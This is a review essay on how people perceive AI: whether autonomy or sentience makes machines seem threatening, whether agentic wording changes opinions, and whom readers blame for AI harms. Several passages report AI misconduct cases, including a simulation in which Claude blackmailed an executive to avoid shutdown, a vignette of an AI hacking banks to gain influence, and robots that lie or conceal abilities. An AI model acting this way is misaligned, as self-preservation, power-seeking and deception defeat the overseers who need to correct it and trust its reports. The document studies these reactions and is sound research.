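*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) suggests that disobedience may matter more than independence in making people feel threatened. The researchers showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and "capable of disregarding human commands", and to others as able only to follow commands.

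People who viewed robots described as autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety (realistic threats) and to what makes humans distinct (identity threats). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of perceived threat statistically accounted for part of the increase in opposition, and realistic threats were often the stronger of the two. This analysis can't prove that perceived threat caused the opposition, because the researchers varied only the description of the robots and measured both reactions afterwards. But the effect of the description on opposition doesn't depend on that analysis, and the Corion experiments did not find that effect.

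The difference may come from what the machines could do and what the researchers asked. It is less likely to come from the fact that Corion was a single example while the questions were about AI as a whole, because Złotowski and colleagues also asked about robots in general.

The robots in the 2017 experiment's video could supposedly refuse an order, while Corion could choose its own actions only when nobody had given it a task. Both count as autonomy, but a robot vacuum cleaner that starts by itself is convenient, while one that won't stop when told to is a problem. If disobedience is what people fear, the 2017 experiment is closer to warnings about loss of control, and the Corion experiments underestimate how strongly people would respond to those warnings. None of the experiments varied disobedience while keeping independence the same, so this is still a guess.

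The policy question in 2017 also fitted the material better. People who had just watched robots gave their views on robotics research, whereas people who had read about an office assistant, Corion, gave their views on AI-enhanced humans. It is also easier to imagine harm from a robot, which has a body, than from Corion, which existed only in a few paragraphs of text.

Finally, the robot experiment predates ChatGPT by more than five years. People now have more experience with AI and more settled opinions about it, so a single description should be less likely to change their views. That would make the Corion results the better guide to how people respond today. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that only a repeat of the robot experiment could show whether the public has changed.

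### Machines that feel are unsettling

Earlier research seems to contradict the finding that autonomy is the more threatening capacity. Gray and Wegner (2012) argued in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that machines unnerve people when they seem able to feel, and that the ability to act has no such effect. They were trying to explain the "uncanny valley", the unease some people report when a robot looks almost human.

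In one experiment, 45 people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could "independently execute actions" and had self-control and the capacity to plan ahead, and a third that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt on scales from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 1.22 for the ordinary supercomputer, 1.36 for the one that could act independently and 3.27 for the one with feelings.

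Other experiments in the paper also linked unease to the belief that a robot can feel. People who watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar were more uneasy when they saw its humanlike face than when they saw only its wiring from behind (1.77 against 1.32). They also thought the robot with the visible face was more capable of feeling, but no more capable of planning. The pattern reversed for humans, as a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear unnerved people more than a man who could not plan or set goals (2.88 against 1.98). Gray and Wegner concluded that people are happy for robots to act, provided the robots don't feel.

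The supercomputer experiment gives fairly strong evidence, for such a small study, that feelings in a computer are unsettling, because the difference was very large. Its evidence that agency is *not* unsettling is weak, because with about 15 people in each group it could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation. The computer with agency was rated 1.36 and the ordinary one 1.22, a d of about 0.4. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is larger than any effect of autonomy on perceived harm in the Corion experiments.

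Later work did find an effect of agency. In online experiments about a new generation of robots, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found that robots able to plan ahead and control themselves seemed eerier than robots that were mere tools, though robots able to feel seemed the eeriest.

Even so, feelings had a stronger effect than agency in both studies, while autonomy had the stronger effect on perceived harm in the Corion experiments. The most likely reason is that unease and perceived harm are different reactions. The earlier experiments measured how a machine made people feel, whereas the harm questions were about what people expected AI to do. A computer that gets hungry is strange enough to be unnerving, but its hunger is no reason to think it will hurt anyone. A computer that sets its own goals is more familiar, from films and today's software, but it is easier to see how it could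 cause damage.

The evidence that autonomy raises perceived harm more than sentience does is not solid. It comes mostly from Experiment 3, where autonomy had an effect of 0.24 and sentience had almost none. In Experiment 2, sentience raised perceived harm about as much as autonomy did in Experiment 1. In Experiment 4, the effect of autonomy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the effect of sentience, about 0.06, was not significant. Pauketat and colleagues also found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across all their outcomes (0.90 against 0.70). That average doesn't measure how frightening sentience is, because it combines perceived mind, where sentience has a very large effect, with perceived harm and bans, where it has little or none.

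Assumed autonomy could also partly explain why most members of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous. The question did not say whether AI with subjective experience and AI without it would be equally autonomous. If respondents assumed that an AI with feelings would also have a will of its own, as readers of the Corion stories tended to do, then many of them were worried about how it might act, although the question asked only about subjective experience.

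## Does wording alone change opinions when the facts stay the same?

Wording seems to matter very little in ordinary articles about how AI works. In a 2026 study, Americans read either an agentic or a mechanistic version of the same articles, and the version had little or no immediate effect on their opinions. But those articles did not warn about AI. Researchers have found effects of wording in health warnings, though the clearest ones involve verbs that make the hazard sound hostile, and some studies point the other way. No known experiment compares agentic and mechanistic wordings of the same argument about AI risk.

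### Viruses that strike and gas that seeps

A health writer can say that people contract a virus or that the virus infects people. Communication researchers call this choice linguistic agency assignment. They expect it to matter because readers tend to see the agent in a sentence as in control. The virus looks like an attacker when it is the agent, but when people are the agent, catching it looks like the result of contact they could have avoided.

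In October 2009, during the H1N1 flu pandemic, Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, and three colleagues tested whether wording changed how people saw the virus. They gave 222 undergraduates one of four fact sheets (UT Austin, *During One of the Earliest Flu Seasons, Researchers Share Subtle Strategy*). The text gave the active role to either the virus or people, and the picture showed either the virus or a creature with a mouth and sharp teeth. Students who read the virus-as-agent text were more afraid of the flu and thought it more severe than those who read the other text. *Communicating Antibiotic Resistance via Linguistic Agency Assignment* (Zhang, Jia and McGlone, 2022) adds that they felt more susceptible and were more inclined to get vaccinated. The picture of the creature did not make the sheet significantly more persuasive.

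A second experiment, reported in *Vicious viruses and vigilant vaccines* (2014), also measured support for a policy. In it, 361 students read an invented editorial in favour of mandatory vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). Some read that "HPV preys on millions of people" and others that "millions of people contract HPV". The editorial also varied whether vaccination guards people or people guard themselves through vaccination. When the virus or the vaccine was the agent, students saw HPV as a more severe threat and supported mandatory vaccination more strongly. This is the closest precedent for the claim that agentic language raises support for regulating AI. However, the editorial argued for the policy that students were asked about, so the wording may have worked by strengthening that argument, and news reports of AI failures often contain no such argument.

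The verbs also differed in how threatening they sounded, so either the grammar or the threatening language could have caused the effects. "Preys on" puts the virus at the front of the sentence and also describes it as a predator. Similarly, in the H1N1 sheets the virus "can strike", while in the comparison version people "can contract" it.

*Giving Radon Gas Life Through Language* reports an experiment in which 843 people read one of three descriptions of radon. One version made people the agents, a second had the gas "seeping", and a third had it "invading". Readers of the "invading" version saw radon as a more severe threat than the other two groups did. Readers of the "seeping" version saw it as no more severe than readers of the version about people did, although "seeping" also made the gas the agent. "Invading" frightened readers more than "seeping" when the recommended precautions were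 moderately effective, but not when they were completely effective.

If readers respond to wording about AI as they do to wording about radon, "the agent altered the log" should alarm them no more than "the log contained an altered line", but "the agent attacked the log" might alarm them more. The comparison may not hold, though, because readers know that a gas has no plans and will take "invading" as a figure of speech, but they may take "the agent lied" literally.

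### Hazards that people help to create

For some hazards, the effect is reversed. UC Davis' *Language shapes perception* summarises a 2015 experiment on colon cancer by Meng Chen, Robert Bell and McGlone, in which readers felt more susceptible after reading "I developed cancer" than after reading "Cancer developed in me". Both sentences use the same verb, so a more menacing verb can't explain the difference.

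The same reversal appeared with antibiotic resistance. In a 2022 experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave 449 people recruited online one of eight versions of a fact sheet. Some read that resistant bacteria "can prey on people at any stage of life", and others read that people "can pick up" the bacteria. Those who read about people picking up the bacteria had stronger intentions to use antibiotics carefully, even though the other wording described the bacteria as predators.

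Zhang and colleagues suggest that the source of the threat matters. Flu and radon reach people from outside, while cancer grows from a person's own cells and antibiotic resistance arises partly from people's misuse of the drugs. For cancer and resistance, wording that makes people the agents may remind them that they can do something. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing mixed results, and the hazards differ in many other ways. Putting people in the active role can also cause resentment. *Pills, Rebel Yells, and Red Dye Spills* (Zhang, Jia and McGlone, 2026) tested another antibiotics fact sheet on 386 people and found that readers of the human-agent versions felt more strongly that the message threatened their freedom.

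It isn't obvious which kind of threat AI would be. Warnings about loss of control describe something like an adversary, but one that people built. A mechanistic account with the developer as its subject ("the company rewarded reports that scored well") resembles the human-agent versions of the health messages, so by Zhang and colleagues' reasoning it might make readers more willing to act. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the antibiotics messages describe a group that includes the reader, and most readers don't work for the AI company they are reading about.

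### The same AI articles in two versions

The 2026 experiment had 815 US participants, recruited through Prolific. The team excluded anyone who had a degree in computer science or a related field, or had taken a course on AI. Participants answered a survey, read a seven- or eight-page packet of three articles, and then answered a second survey. The team tested comprehension after each article.

Two of the five packets were about large language models. They contained the same explainer, magazine feature and company announcement, edited to use agentic language in one packet and mechanistic language in the other. Two more packets did the same for recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The fifth, which the team called the "Doomsday" packet, contained warnings about AI and came in only one version.

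The team made texts more agentic by using verbs associated with people and presenting the AI as the one acting. They made texts more mechanistic by using plainer verbs or describing the AI as a tool that people use. These edits change mental vocabulary and grammar together, so the experiment, unlike the radon study, could not separate the effects of the two.

The magazine feature shows how much the wording differed between versions. It describes a language model that seems unable to do arithmetic until researchers accidentally leave the training running for days. In the agentic version, models in such cases "all of a sudden have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on". In the mechanistic version, their "accuracy would be consistently low before all of a sudden improving". In the agentic version of OpenAI's announcement of its o1 models, the models "spend more time thinking before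 they respond", while in the mechanistic version they "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs".

The surveys produced 13 measures. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various mishaps. They also gave their views on loss of control, whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. For each measure, the team compared how much opinions changed among readers of the agentic and mechanistic versions. Comparing changes was sensible because the two language-model groups differed before reading anything, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, in how positively they saw AI's effect on society. After reading, both groups had become more positive by 0.13 points.

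When the team combined the data for the two technologies, they found evidence against an effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers. The table gives Bayes factors in favour of no effect for some of the measures. The team treated values above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

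| Measure | Language models | Recommendation systems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| The AI's responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| AI's effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |
| AI will match teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |

These results fit Inie and colleagues' finding that humanlike descriptions had no general effect on trust in AI products. But the combined Bayes factors are all below 10, so the evidence is only moderate by the team's own standard.

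### How small an effect could the experiment miss?

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative to "no effect" predicts. The team expected effects to be spread around zero with a standard deviation, τ, of one-eighth of the scale's width. On the five-point scales, which are four points wide, that is half a point. With a normal approximation, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

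BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−z²τ² / (2(τ² + s²)))

Here s is the standard error of the estimated effect and z is the estimate divided by s. For the combined result on loss of control, the published p-values imply that s is about 0.06. With τ at 0.5, an estimated effect of 0.05 points would give a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of no effect, and an estimate of 0.1 would give about 2. So if agentic wording really shifted opinion by 0.05 points, the analysis would most likely still favour no effect. A Bayes factor in favour of no effect is therefore evidence only against effects near the size the team was looking for.

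The team also tried other values of τ. When they halved it, the number of separate results with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from 17 to 5, out of 26 (13 for each technology). None of the 26 showed even moderate evidence *for* an effect at any value they tried. We can therefore safely say that wording did not have a large effect on these readers, but the evidence against a small effect is much weaker.

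The team makes much the same point, adding that a small effect could still matter if it reaches a very large audience, and that repeated exposure might have a larger effect than one sitting. A person who reads about AI "thinking" every day for a year might be influenced more than someone who reads three articles for a survey.

### The two versions differed in more than wording

Some of the edits changed the content as well as the wording. In the agentic version of the magazine feature, an OpenAI team is trying to stop "a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue". In the mechanistic version, the same team wants "predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models", which doesn't mention that danger. Understanding these models is also a step towards "controlling" future ones in one version and towards improving their "reliability" in the other.

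These slips make the results more convincing in one respect, because the agentic version did not clearly change opinions even though it had more alarming facts as well as more humanlike language. But if a later study with the same texts did find an effect on fear, researchers couldn't attribute it to the wording alone.

The experiment also didn't measure perceived mind. If opinions didn't change, the agentic articles may have failed to make language models seem more mindlike. That would mean wording doesn't affect policy by changing perceived mind, at least for people who already know chatbots well (89% of participants had used one). Alternatively, the articles may have made the models seem more mindlike without changing readers' opinions, which would suggest that perceived mind matters less than many people assume.

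The closest thing to evidence on this is a writing task in which participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, both before and after reading. A language model counted the humanlike phrases in their descriptions. For the language-model packets, the Bayes factor was 17.96 in favour of no difference between the versions, so reading that models think and have epiphanies didn't make people write about a chatbot in more humanlike terms. This supports the first explanation only weakly, because someone who writes "the chatbot explains" may simply be using the normal verb for what the picture shows.

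The team also reports "strong evidence" that people who read the Doomsday packet used more humanlike phrases afterwards. But the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is below 3 and therefore inconclusive by their own standard, so either the number or the description must be wrong. Because of this, and because participants described a different picture the second time, the result is best set aside until the team corrects or explains it.

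### What happened to views on loss of control

Loss of control is the most important measure for warnings about AI, and the one where the combined result obscures the most. Agreement that people might lose control fell by 0.29 points among readers of the agentic language-model packet and by 0.41 among readers of the mechanistic one, so it fell 0.12 points less in the agentic group. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction. The two differences nearly cancel when averaged, and the combined Bayes factor of 7.14 reflects this.

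But there are good reasons not to average the results across technologies. Warnings about AI refusing to be shut down are not about film recommenders, and if agentic wording makes any AI sound dangerous, it should be the kind that people can already imagine acting alone. The team's test of whether the effect of wording differed between the technologies was inconclusive for loss of control. The result for language models should therefore be considered separately, but it is also inconclusive, since the published p-value of 0.122 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.27 points.

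The estimate of 0.12 is about a sixth of a standard deviation of the changes in opinion. The Corion stories, which changed what the assistant could do, had an effect of about the same size on perceived harm. The estimate is weak evidence of an effect, since it is one of 26 comparisons and could easily be noise. But the experiment also doesn't show that agentic descriptions of language models have no effect on fears of losing control.

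The survey questions made a small effect harder to find. Before reading, all participants rated fairly mild statements, such as that people may come to rely on AI too much. Afterwards, they rated stronger ones, including that people may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. All four groups that read explainers agreed less with the second set, probably because it is harder to agree with. Using different questions doesn't favour either version of an article, but it measures change less precisely than asking the same questions twice. Both sets also use agentic language, such as AI systems that "act in ways that are not fully understood", so readers of the mechanistic articles still encountered it in the survey.

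### What the Doomsday packet changed

The fifth packet tested whether reading a few articles can change opinions at all. It contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down.

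After reading the packet, the 97 participants had a less positive view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 36.87). Results for the other measures either were inconclusive or favoured no change, as they did for the responsibility of users and developers. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd because the packet was about AIs that seek power and resist shutdown.

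The Doomsday analysis compared these readers' answers with their earlier ones, without a control group. This is a particular problem for safety testing and loss of control, where the questions changed between surveys. But the other four groups answered the same questions as these readers, so their average changes can serve as a rough comparison.

| Packet | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
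|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, agentic | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, mechanistic | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, agentic | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanistic | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The explainers made people slightly more positive about safety testing and AI's effect on society, while the Doomsday packet made people more negative. On both measures, the gap between the Doomsday group and the average of the other groups is about half a point, which is larger than the change the team tested. Without a control group, the team probably understated these effects.

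The table also suggests why the packet seemed to have no clear effect on views about loss of control. As the questions became more extreme, agreement fell by more than half a point on average in the other groups but by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, who ended up about 0.4 points more worried than the others. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.09 for that gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

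It is less certain how much of this gap is due to the Doomsday packet. Participants who had just read about film recommenders may have had them in mind when they answered questions about "AI systems", and few people worry about being unable to turn those off. When the Doomsday packet is compared with only the language-model packets, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 points, a little more than twice its standard error. The Doomsday packet probably made people more worried about losing control of AI, but the effect was modest for seven or eight pages of warnings.

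The team concludes from the contrast between the packets that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording. That is probably right, since the Doomsday packet clearly changed some opinions and the edits to the explainers changed none. But the Doomsday packet's language is also as agentic as anything in the experiment. The Anthropic report in the packet attributes the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and describes models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". Without a mechanistic version of the packet, there is no way to tell how much of its effect came from this wording.

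### The missing experiment

What nobody appears to have published is an experiment that gives people the same warning about AI in an agentic and a mechanistic version. Petersen and Almor come close, with one medical failure told in two ways, but their question was who bears responsibility for it. The Doomsday packet would be a good place to start. A mechanistic version of the blackmail report might read:

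> In the simulation, the system received emails about an executive's affair and his plan to shut it down. It then generated a message that made silence about the affair conditional on cancelling the shutdown.

A study could test whether wording matters more when a text describes a danger by writing both a warning and an explainer in agentic and mechanistic versions. The health studies give some reason to expect that it does, because every version of their texts presented a threat. An explainer about how language models process text contains little danger for agentic verbs to amplify.

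The radon result suggests adding a third version of the warning, in which the AI is the subject of verbs that don't imply a motive, such as "Claude sent the executive a message" rather than "Claude chose to blackmail the executive". If the second sentence alarmed people and the first did not, writers could keep the AI as the subject and avoid verbs that imply a motive. The test would also need to measure how much of a mind readers think the AI has and ask them what they think happened.

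Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two versions of a warning, researchers would need about 700 readers for each version. To show that wording has an effect 0.15 standard deviations larger in warnings than in explainers, they would need about 1,400 readers in each of four groups, or 5,600 in total. The 2026 experiment had 815 people, spread over five packets.

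## Whom do people blame when the AI is described as the one that acted?

When a story presents an AI as an independent agent, people tend to hold the AI more responsible for what happened. There is little good evidence that they then hold its developer less responsible, which is the effect critics of agentic language worry about. The person using the AI seems more likely than the developer to be held less responsible. Most of the experiments changed what the AI did as well as how the story described it, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone.

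### Who toppled the candle

Petersen and Almor based their chatbot stories on the candle sentences in Fausey and Boroditsky's *How much for a transitive?* (2010), a study of accidents. In one experiment, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs. Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentic version she "toppled the candle" and "overturned the table". In the other version "the candle toppled" and "the table overturned". On a blame scale from 1 to 7, readers of the agentic version gave her 4.83 and the others gave her 4.01 (d = 0.53). Readers of the agentic version also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935, compared with $689). In another experiment, 179 students first learned how much blame a review panel had assigned to her. Those who read the agentic version still asked her to pay 26% more than the others did.

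These readers might have inferred something about the facts from the wording, since "she toppled the candle" could suggest that she was clumsy. So Fausey and Boroditsky also used an event that people could watch, the tearing of Janet Jackson's costume during a dance move with Justin Timberlake in the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show. They had 589 people read either that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and about two-thirds also watched the video. Readers of the agentic text assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame, and the others assigned him 30%. Watching the video did not detectably change the effect.

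Participants had to divide the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. They assigned 43% to chance after reading the non-agentic text and 34% after reading the agentic one. Jackson's share was about 27% in both cases, so nearly all the extra blame Timberlake got from the agentic text came out of the share assigned to chance. The wording also made no difference to how large a fine people wanted for the broadcaster, CBS. These results are a reason for caution about expecting agentic language about AI to take blame away from companies.

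Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments and confirmed the results in English. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment. The finding looks solid for English speakers judging a human.

Outside experiments, people's views about who is to blame can influence how they describe an event. In the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, 76% of cases with the phrase "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict, against 70% of cases with "it broke". But as Fausey and Boroditsky point out, people may have chosen agentic language for defendants who were more clearly guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* gives some support for this, finding that people who watched an event were more likely to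 describe it agentically if they thought the outcome was intentional. Similarly, a reporter may write "the AI lied" because they have already decided that it did.

### The chatbot that gave bad advice

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor tested whether the effect extends from a person, like Mrs. Smith, to an AI. In their story, a home cure for a cold from a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." puts several people in hospital and kills one. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina. After they excluded those who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story, 122 remained, 57 who had read the Agent version and 65 who had read the Instrument version. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100, and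 then rated their own experience with AI.

Petersen and Almor report that students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible in the Agent version, while more experienced students did not (z = 2.13, p = 0.032 for the interaction). Students overall held the company less responsible in the Agent version (z = −2.01, p = 0.036). They conclude that agentic language can lead even experienced people to assign too little responsibility to AI companies.

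The average ratings show neither effect.

| Average responsibility, 1 to 100 | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average is slightly *higher* in the Agent version. Many students chose 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor warn that averages are not very informative here and use a statistical model designed for such data. The medians also barely differ, at 50 in both versions for the AI and 72 against 71 for the company.

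The model could show the company's responsibility falling even though the average rose because it lets the effect of wording depend on experience, so there is no single effect of wording. Unless the researchers first centre the experience scores, the main effect is the difference between the versions for people at the zero point of the scale, who have hardly any experience. Its sign also depends on which version is the baseline, which makes the company result doubtful. The wording and interaction terms have the same signs for the company (−2.01 and 2.42) as for the AI (−1.86 and 2.13). For the AI, Petersen and Almor interpret these signs to mean that inexperienced students assigned more responsibility in the Agent version. If they coded both models the same way, inexperienced students also held the company more responsible in that version, and only more experienced students held it less responsible.

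That reading would fit the averages, since most of the students were inexperienced (the median was 10 out of 100). It would also reverse the paper's practical warning for most of its participants. The published figures aren't enough to test it, but someone could check it using the public data. The p-value for the company is also slightly off, as a z of −2.01 corresponds to about 0.044.

The interaction for the AI has its own weaknesses. Its p-value of 0.032 is one of several, and it comes from a model that Petersen and Almor chose because it fitted best. They stopped collecting data once the estimated effect size had hardly changed over 15 consecutive participants, which they took as a sign that the estimate was close to the true value. But after a hundred participants, 15 more will rarely change an estimate much, even if it is wrong. Also, only the Agent version states that the chatbot "made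 an error", so the two versions differ in more than grammar and mental verbs.

The study's averages set a rough limit on the effect of the Agent version on the AI's responsibility, with an implied 95% confidence interval of about −12 to 13 points. An effect as large as the one on Mrs. Smith would be about 18 points, which is outside that range. So the students did not, on average, respond to the chatbot's wording as strongly as readers respond to wording about a person. The larger 2026 experiment with two versions of the same AI articles also found moderate evidence against an effect on the AI's responsibility. Experience may protect people, particularly experts, from agentic wording, but 122 undergraduates are not enough to establish this.

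### An AI artist

Effects are stronger when the story changes along with the language. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500. Christie's said in its publicity that an artificial intelligence had created it. The money went to a Paris art collective that had selected the picture and apparently reused code by a 19-year-old programmer, who received nothing.

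In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants a story with four human roles. A technologist creates the learning algorithm, a crowd produces the images it learns from, an artist trains it, and a curator picks the final work. The story ends with either a prestigious sale or a fine for breaching copyright. Some participants read that the AI was the artist's tool, and others read that it was an artist itself.

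Readers of the agent version held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, but they also held the technologist more responsible. Judging from the published statistics, there were about 320 participants, and each shift was between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The paper prints a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI, which does not match its test statistic, but a second analysis gives 0.007. Readers of the agent version also allocated less of the award or fine to the artist and more to the technologist.

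In this story, the technologist is most like an AI developer, and the artist is most like a user. If a machine can make art by itself, its operator has done less and its builder has done something more remarkable. Describing an AI as an agent therefore doesn't necessarily make people hold everyone around it less responsible.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differed in the AI's behaviour as well as in the language. The artist contributes less when the AI works independently, so it was reasonable for readers to give the artist less credit.

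An earlier experiment in the paper kept the description the same and measured how humanlike participants thought the AI was. Those above the median gave the AI more responsibility than the rest did (4.75 against 3.03). They also gave more to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist. Seeing the AI as humanlike correlated more strongly with holding it responsible when the story ended in a fine (0.50) than when it ended in a sale (0.21).

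### When the AI breaks the law

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. The versions of the story differ in how much of the plan was the AI's own. Just over 50 people from the UK and US read each version and rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose the goal | Who chose to hack | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
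|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User | AI | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI | AI | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the AI chose to hack the banks itself, its blame rose by 26 points and the user's fell by 37. These changes are large, but the user's conduct also differed between the two cases. In one, the user ordered a bank robbery, while in the other the user only asked the AI to make money and so was less guilty.

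More surprisingly, people blamed the AI no more in the last version than in the one before it, where it chose a criminal method to achieve someone else's harmless goal. In the last version, the AI worked out that money would increase its influence over society and pursued it without being asked, which is close to what warnings about loss of control describe. Groups of this size could easily miss a difference of ten points, but choosing the harmful act seems to matter most for blame, and seeking power seems to add little. The user did nothing wrong in the last version but still received 49 points.

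In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm, even though it was far removed from the hacking. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user as a cause but not their ratings of the AI. People were apparently willing to hold both the AI and its developer responsible.

Courts can't assign blame to an AI, because it is not a legal person and cannot owe damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame when people learn this. They asked 199 US participants to each act as a juror in two of four cases. In one of the four, an AI system deletes a company's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that offers the system). Then they learned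 that the AI could not be at fault and divided it again.

Of the jurors who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Three other jurors, in a case about a leaked manuscript, began with exactly the same percentages and then went separate ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
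| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the deployer. Juror B kept the other three parties' shares in proportion, so the deployer's share rose from 40% to 47% (40 of the remaining 85 points). Juror C reduced the deployer's share, even though there was more fault to distribute among the three, and more than doubled the victim's.

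Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements (73%) if the deployer should take on the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if everyone's share may rise in proportion. Some of that 27% may be noise, because people seldom give the same percentages twice and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still included. But the 73% is hard to dismiss, and it shows that when people can no longer blame the AI, they often don't give its full share to the deployer.

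Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI were barely more inclined to blame it. The AI's share of fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, neither reliably different from zero. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.50 in the art experiment, and with Gray and colleagues' finding that characters with more Agency seem to deserve more punishment. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems people use in daily life. A juror can think ChatGPT has no self-control and still believe the system in the story acted on its own. Blame probably depends more on how people see the particular AI that caused the harm than on their general view of AI.

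### Can a machine lie?

Blame usually depends on intent as well as action. "The agent lied" is a more serious accusation than "the agent filed a false report" because lying requires an intent to deceive, but only for readers who accept that a machine can lie.

Most people apparently think a robot can lie. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told 333 US participants about Ken, who works at a hotel reception desk. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Half the participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and half that he was an advanced robot. When the statement was false, 92% of each group said that Ken had lied. Participants also blamed the human and the robot about equally.

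In other versions of the story, the manager has gone out without Ken knowing, so what Ken says to deceive the guest happens to be true. Here 75% said that the human lied and 64% said that the robot did, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were significantly less willing to say that the robot intended to deceive than that the human did, but roughly three-quarters or more saw an intention to deceive in every version.

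These answers came from yes-or-no questions, and someone who says "yes, the robot lied" may mean it loosely, as people say that a car refuses to start. Kneer reports some evidence against this loose reading. In the experiments in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), people ascribed knowledge to an AI about as readily as to a human or a group. When offered the option of saying that the AI had "knowledge" only in scare quotes, most declined.

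The hotel story makes it easy for readers to say the robot lied, though. It states what Ken "thinks" and that the robot can make its own decisions, so the text already supplies half of what makes a statement a lie. In a real AI failure, people usually dispute whether the system had any such belief. Kneer also compared a robot with a human, not two descriptions of the same robot. His results suggest readers will take "the agent lied" as a literal accusation, but don't show how much more people would blame an agent that "lied" than one that "filed a false report".

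No direct replication of the hotel experiment appears to have been published. The closest later work is *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. Each of its 498 participants read about a robot that lied, concealed an ability or internal state, or displayed one it didn't have. They judged concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. The paper suggests that people who discover a robot's hidden abilities may feel betrayed. An agent that hides what it can do, or what it has done, may therefore provoke a stronger reaction than one that says something false.

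It is less clear whether people think a machine can mean harm. Ken's case doesn't test this, because Ken only wants to spare his manager an interruption. Kneer cites other work in which people described artificial agents as reckless, meaning that the agents knew of a serious risk and went ahead, which is different from intending harm. People are also selective about the intentions they ascribe. In a study he cites, Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people were unwilling to say that an AI *wanted* to make a painting, even when they accepted the result as art.

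### Do agentic terms protect companies?

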